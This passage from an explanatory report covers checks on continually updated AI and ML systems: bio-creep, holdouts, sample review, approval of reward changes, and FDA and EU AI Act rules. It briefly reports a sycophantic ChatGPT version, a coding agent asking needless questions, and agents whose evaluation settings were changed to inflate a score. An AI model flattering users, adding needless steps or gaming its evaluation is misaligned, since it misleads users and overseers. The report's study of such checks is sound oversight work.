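| No updates allowed | 78.8% | 78.7% |
| The latest approved version | 71.5% | 71.9% |
| The original version | 77.9% | 77.8% |
| Every version approved so far | 77.8% | 78.1% |

When each update was compared with the latest version, the program lost about seven points on both measures after an average of fewer than ten approved updates. Statisticians call this problem "bio-creep" in drug trials, where a series of drugs that are each "not much worse" than the last can end with one that is much worse than the first.

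Comparing only with the original has a weakness too. In a second simulation, the proposals improved for 15 steps and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The original was poor, so almost any proposal beat it, and the program lost much of its earlier gains. It ended at 74.9% on both measures, compared with 79.9% when each update had to match every version approved so far. That stricter rule delays good updates. When every proposal was a large improvement, average sensitivity over the whole run was 75.3% under the strict rule and 77.1% when updates had to match only the latest version.

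These simulations mostly assume that the patients stay the same. If a product's users change, a score from last January is no longer a fair standard, and the company has to run the old version again on current cases. Feng and colleagues found that no automatic rule they studied could control errors indefinitely without giving up many improvements. They suggest that experts do a thorough analysis every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic rule. A company that updates its model daily could do the thorough analysis every month.

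### Long-term holdouts

In a holdout, the company keeps a random group of live users, perhaps 1%, on an older version for months as a fixed baseline while everyone else gets the updates. The difference between the groups measures the combined effect of the updates.

Keeping a holdout group of users on the old version can expose gains that weren't real. If 50 changes each raised revenue by 0.2% in their own tests, the combined gain should be about 10.5%. If revenue is only 4% higher than in the holdout, then chance, fading novelty or changes that cancel each other out account for the rest. If someone later thinks of a new way to measure quality, they can also apply it to both groups immediately, because the old version still has users.

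The people in the holdout go without improvements, and engineers have to keep old code running. When models learn continuously, a frozen model also goes out of date. This happened to MSN's policies within days, so almost any new model would look good next to one from six months ago. To test whether a new reward does harm, a company could instead keep the old reward for the holdout and retrain both groups' models on current data. The two models would also have to learn separately, as in the later weeks of Meta's bandit test.

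Some effects spread between the groups. If a new feed promotes a rumor, people in the holdout may hear it from their friends, and the comparison will then understate the harm.

### Reading a sample

When there are too many outputs to read, a person can still read a random sample of a few hundred to estimate how common a fault is. Rare faults require a larger sample. A person has to read about 3,000 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a fault that affects one in 1,000.

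Reviewers can work more efficiently by running the old and new versions on the same requests and reading the results that differ most. Suppose 2% of 10,000 conversations are with the kind of susceptible users that Williams and colleagues simulated. If the new chatbot's replies changed mostly for those users, their conversations might make up 25 of the 100 most-changed, compared with about two in a random 100. Reviewers can likewise look at the situations in which a contextual bandit's choice probabilities have changed most.

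The sample of cases that changed most between versions misses faults that both versions share, so it can't replace the random sample. It also misses slow drift if the older version is only a day old. Neither sample reveals a pattern like the one in the job ads, where each case looks fine on its own.

### Approval for changes to the reward

Cursor's five-hour cycle can produce about 1,750 checkpoints a year, but the reward presumably changes far less often. A company can therefore require a named person to approve each change to the reward, and keep the reward in a file that the software being trained can't edit.

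The approver needs more than the formula. A list of real cases that the old and new rewards rank differently would help, such as the concert video that drops below another because its viewer has stopped clicking. A product manager can judge whether that result is right without understanding how the model learns.

The rule should also require approval for changes to anything that affects which rewards the model receives, such as the data-cleaning rule behind Composer's broken tool calls, and to settings that affect the evaluation, such as RecEvolve's batch size. A change of learning algorithm should need approval too, since that was enough to raise prices in the pricing simulation. The rule would still miss some ways of raising an unchanged reward.

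### Rules for products that change after approval

Companies choose most of these checks themselves. Medical software is an exception, because a regulator has to approve it before sale, and an algorithm that keeps changing doesn't fit that process easily. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) at first approved only "locked" algorithms and reviewed later updates separately. In 2019 it proposed that manufacturers describe in advance what changes they would make and how they would test them.

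Congress gave this idea a legal basis in December 2022. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan to the FDA, describing the intended changes, how the company will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

Feng and colleagues discuss ContaCT as an example of software that might change. The program alerts specialists to possible blocked arteries in brain scans and had a sensitivity of 87%. A plan for such a program might allow retraining on more scans as long as sensitivity on new cases stays at 87% or higher. A plan that only required each version to come within one percentage point of the last version's sensitivity would permit the slow decline in the simulation.

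The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring and some medical devices. Under *Article 43*, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which *Recital 128* describes as a change that may affect the system's compliance or a change in its intended purpose. Systems that keep learning don't need a new assessment for changes that the provider determined in advance and included in the first one. For most of the listed uses, including hiring, the provider carries out the assessment itself, without an outside body.

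*Article 15* also requires developers of systems that keep learning to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs feed back into the data the systems use later. A hiring program has this problem if it picks which applicants to interview and then learns from those picks. *Recital 155* calls for providers to keep monitoring their systems after sale, partly because of the risks from continued learning.

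It is unclear which changes count as a substantial modification. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose members include Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, discusses several cases. In one, a retailer retrains its hiring software on the last twelve months of applications, which may slightly change how well it works for different demographic groups. In another, the retailer adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the cutoff for the shortlist, without changing the code or the training data. Whether such changes count may depend on whether the provider foresaw them in the first assessment, so a provider can avoid later assessments by describing future changes broadly at the start. Feng and colleagues saw the same incentive in the FDA's proposal. In June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still writing guidelines on the question.

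Checking one system at a time can also miss effects on others. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital where one program rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that rating to set how easily its alarms go off afterward. An update may improve the first program and stay within that program's plan, yet make the second less reliable even though nobody changed it.

These high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It did not postpone Article 43, but it did postpone the requirements used in the assessments that article requires, so Article 43 has little practical effect before those dates.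 Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterward, but those that public authorities use have a separate deadline of August 2030.

A different EU law, the Digital Services Act, already applies to the largest online services, which are platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess systemic risks, such as harm to minors, public health or elections, at least once a year and before they deploy a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must also reduce the risks they find and pay for an independent audit every year. The 2026 amendment makes these assessments and audits the starting point for judging AI built into such services.

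A new recommendation system could well require an assessment before launch, but a single day's weight update almost certainly wouldn't. The yearly assessment therefore has to detect the combined effect of a few hundred updates, which is possible only if the platform kept last year's version or a holdout for comparison.

### Which check catches which failure

| Failure | Check that could catch it | What the check needs |
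|---|---|---|
| OneNote's missing users | Group-size test | The planned split, or recorded propensities for a bandit |
| The shop's double-counted purchases | Guardrail on payments received | A record that the bug doesn't affect |
| Bing's broken search results | Guardrail on sessions per user, or reading a sample | Enough traffic, or someone who opens the page |
| The flattering version of ChatGPT | Sycophancy test before deployment | Authority to block a version that users like |
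| Composer's broken tool calls | Approval for reward changes | Data-discarding rules that count as part of the reward |
| Composer's needless questions | Guardrail on the share of replies with edits | A fixed baseline |
| A smaller batch that raised RecEvolve's score | Approval for changes to the evaluation | Settings that the agents can't edit alone |
| A chatbot that harms 2% of its users | Reading the most-changed conversations | An older version to compare with |
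| Job ads that reach mostly men | Guardrail on the audience by sex and race | Data or estimates about who saw the ad |
| Pricing bandits that raise prices | Price cap | An estimate of the competitive price |
| A loss of 0.1% a day | Fixed baseline or holdout | A measure of the quality that is declining |

No check in the table covers a harm that nobody thought to measure. Reading a sample comes closest, because a person can notice a problem without having a test for it, as OpenAI's testers did. But the harm has to be visible in the sample. Someone looking through recommended videos can't tell that the people who watch them are sleeping less. A holdout could reveal the difference, but only if someone thought to ask both groups how they sleep.
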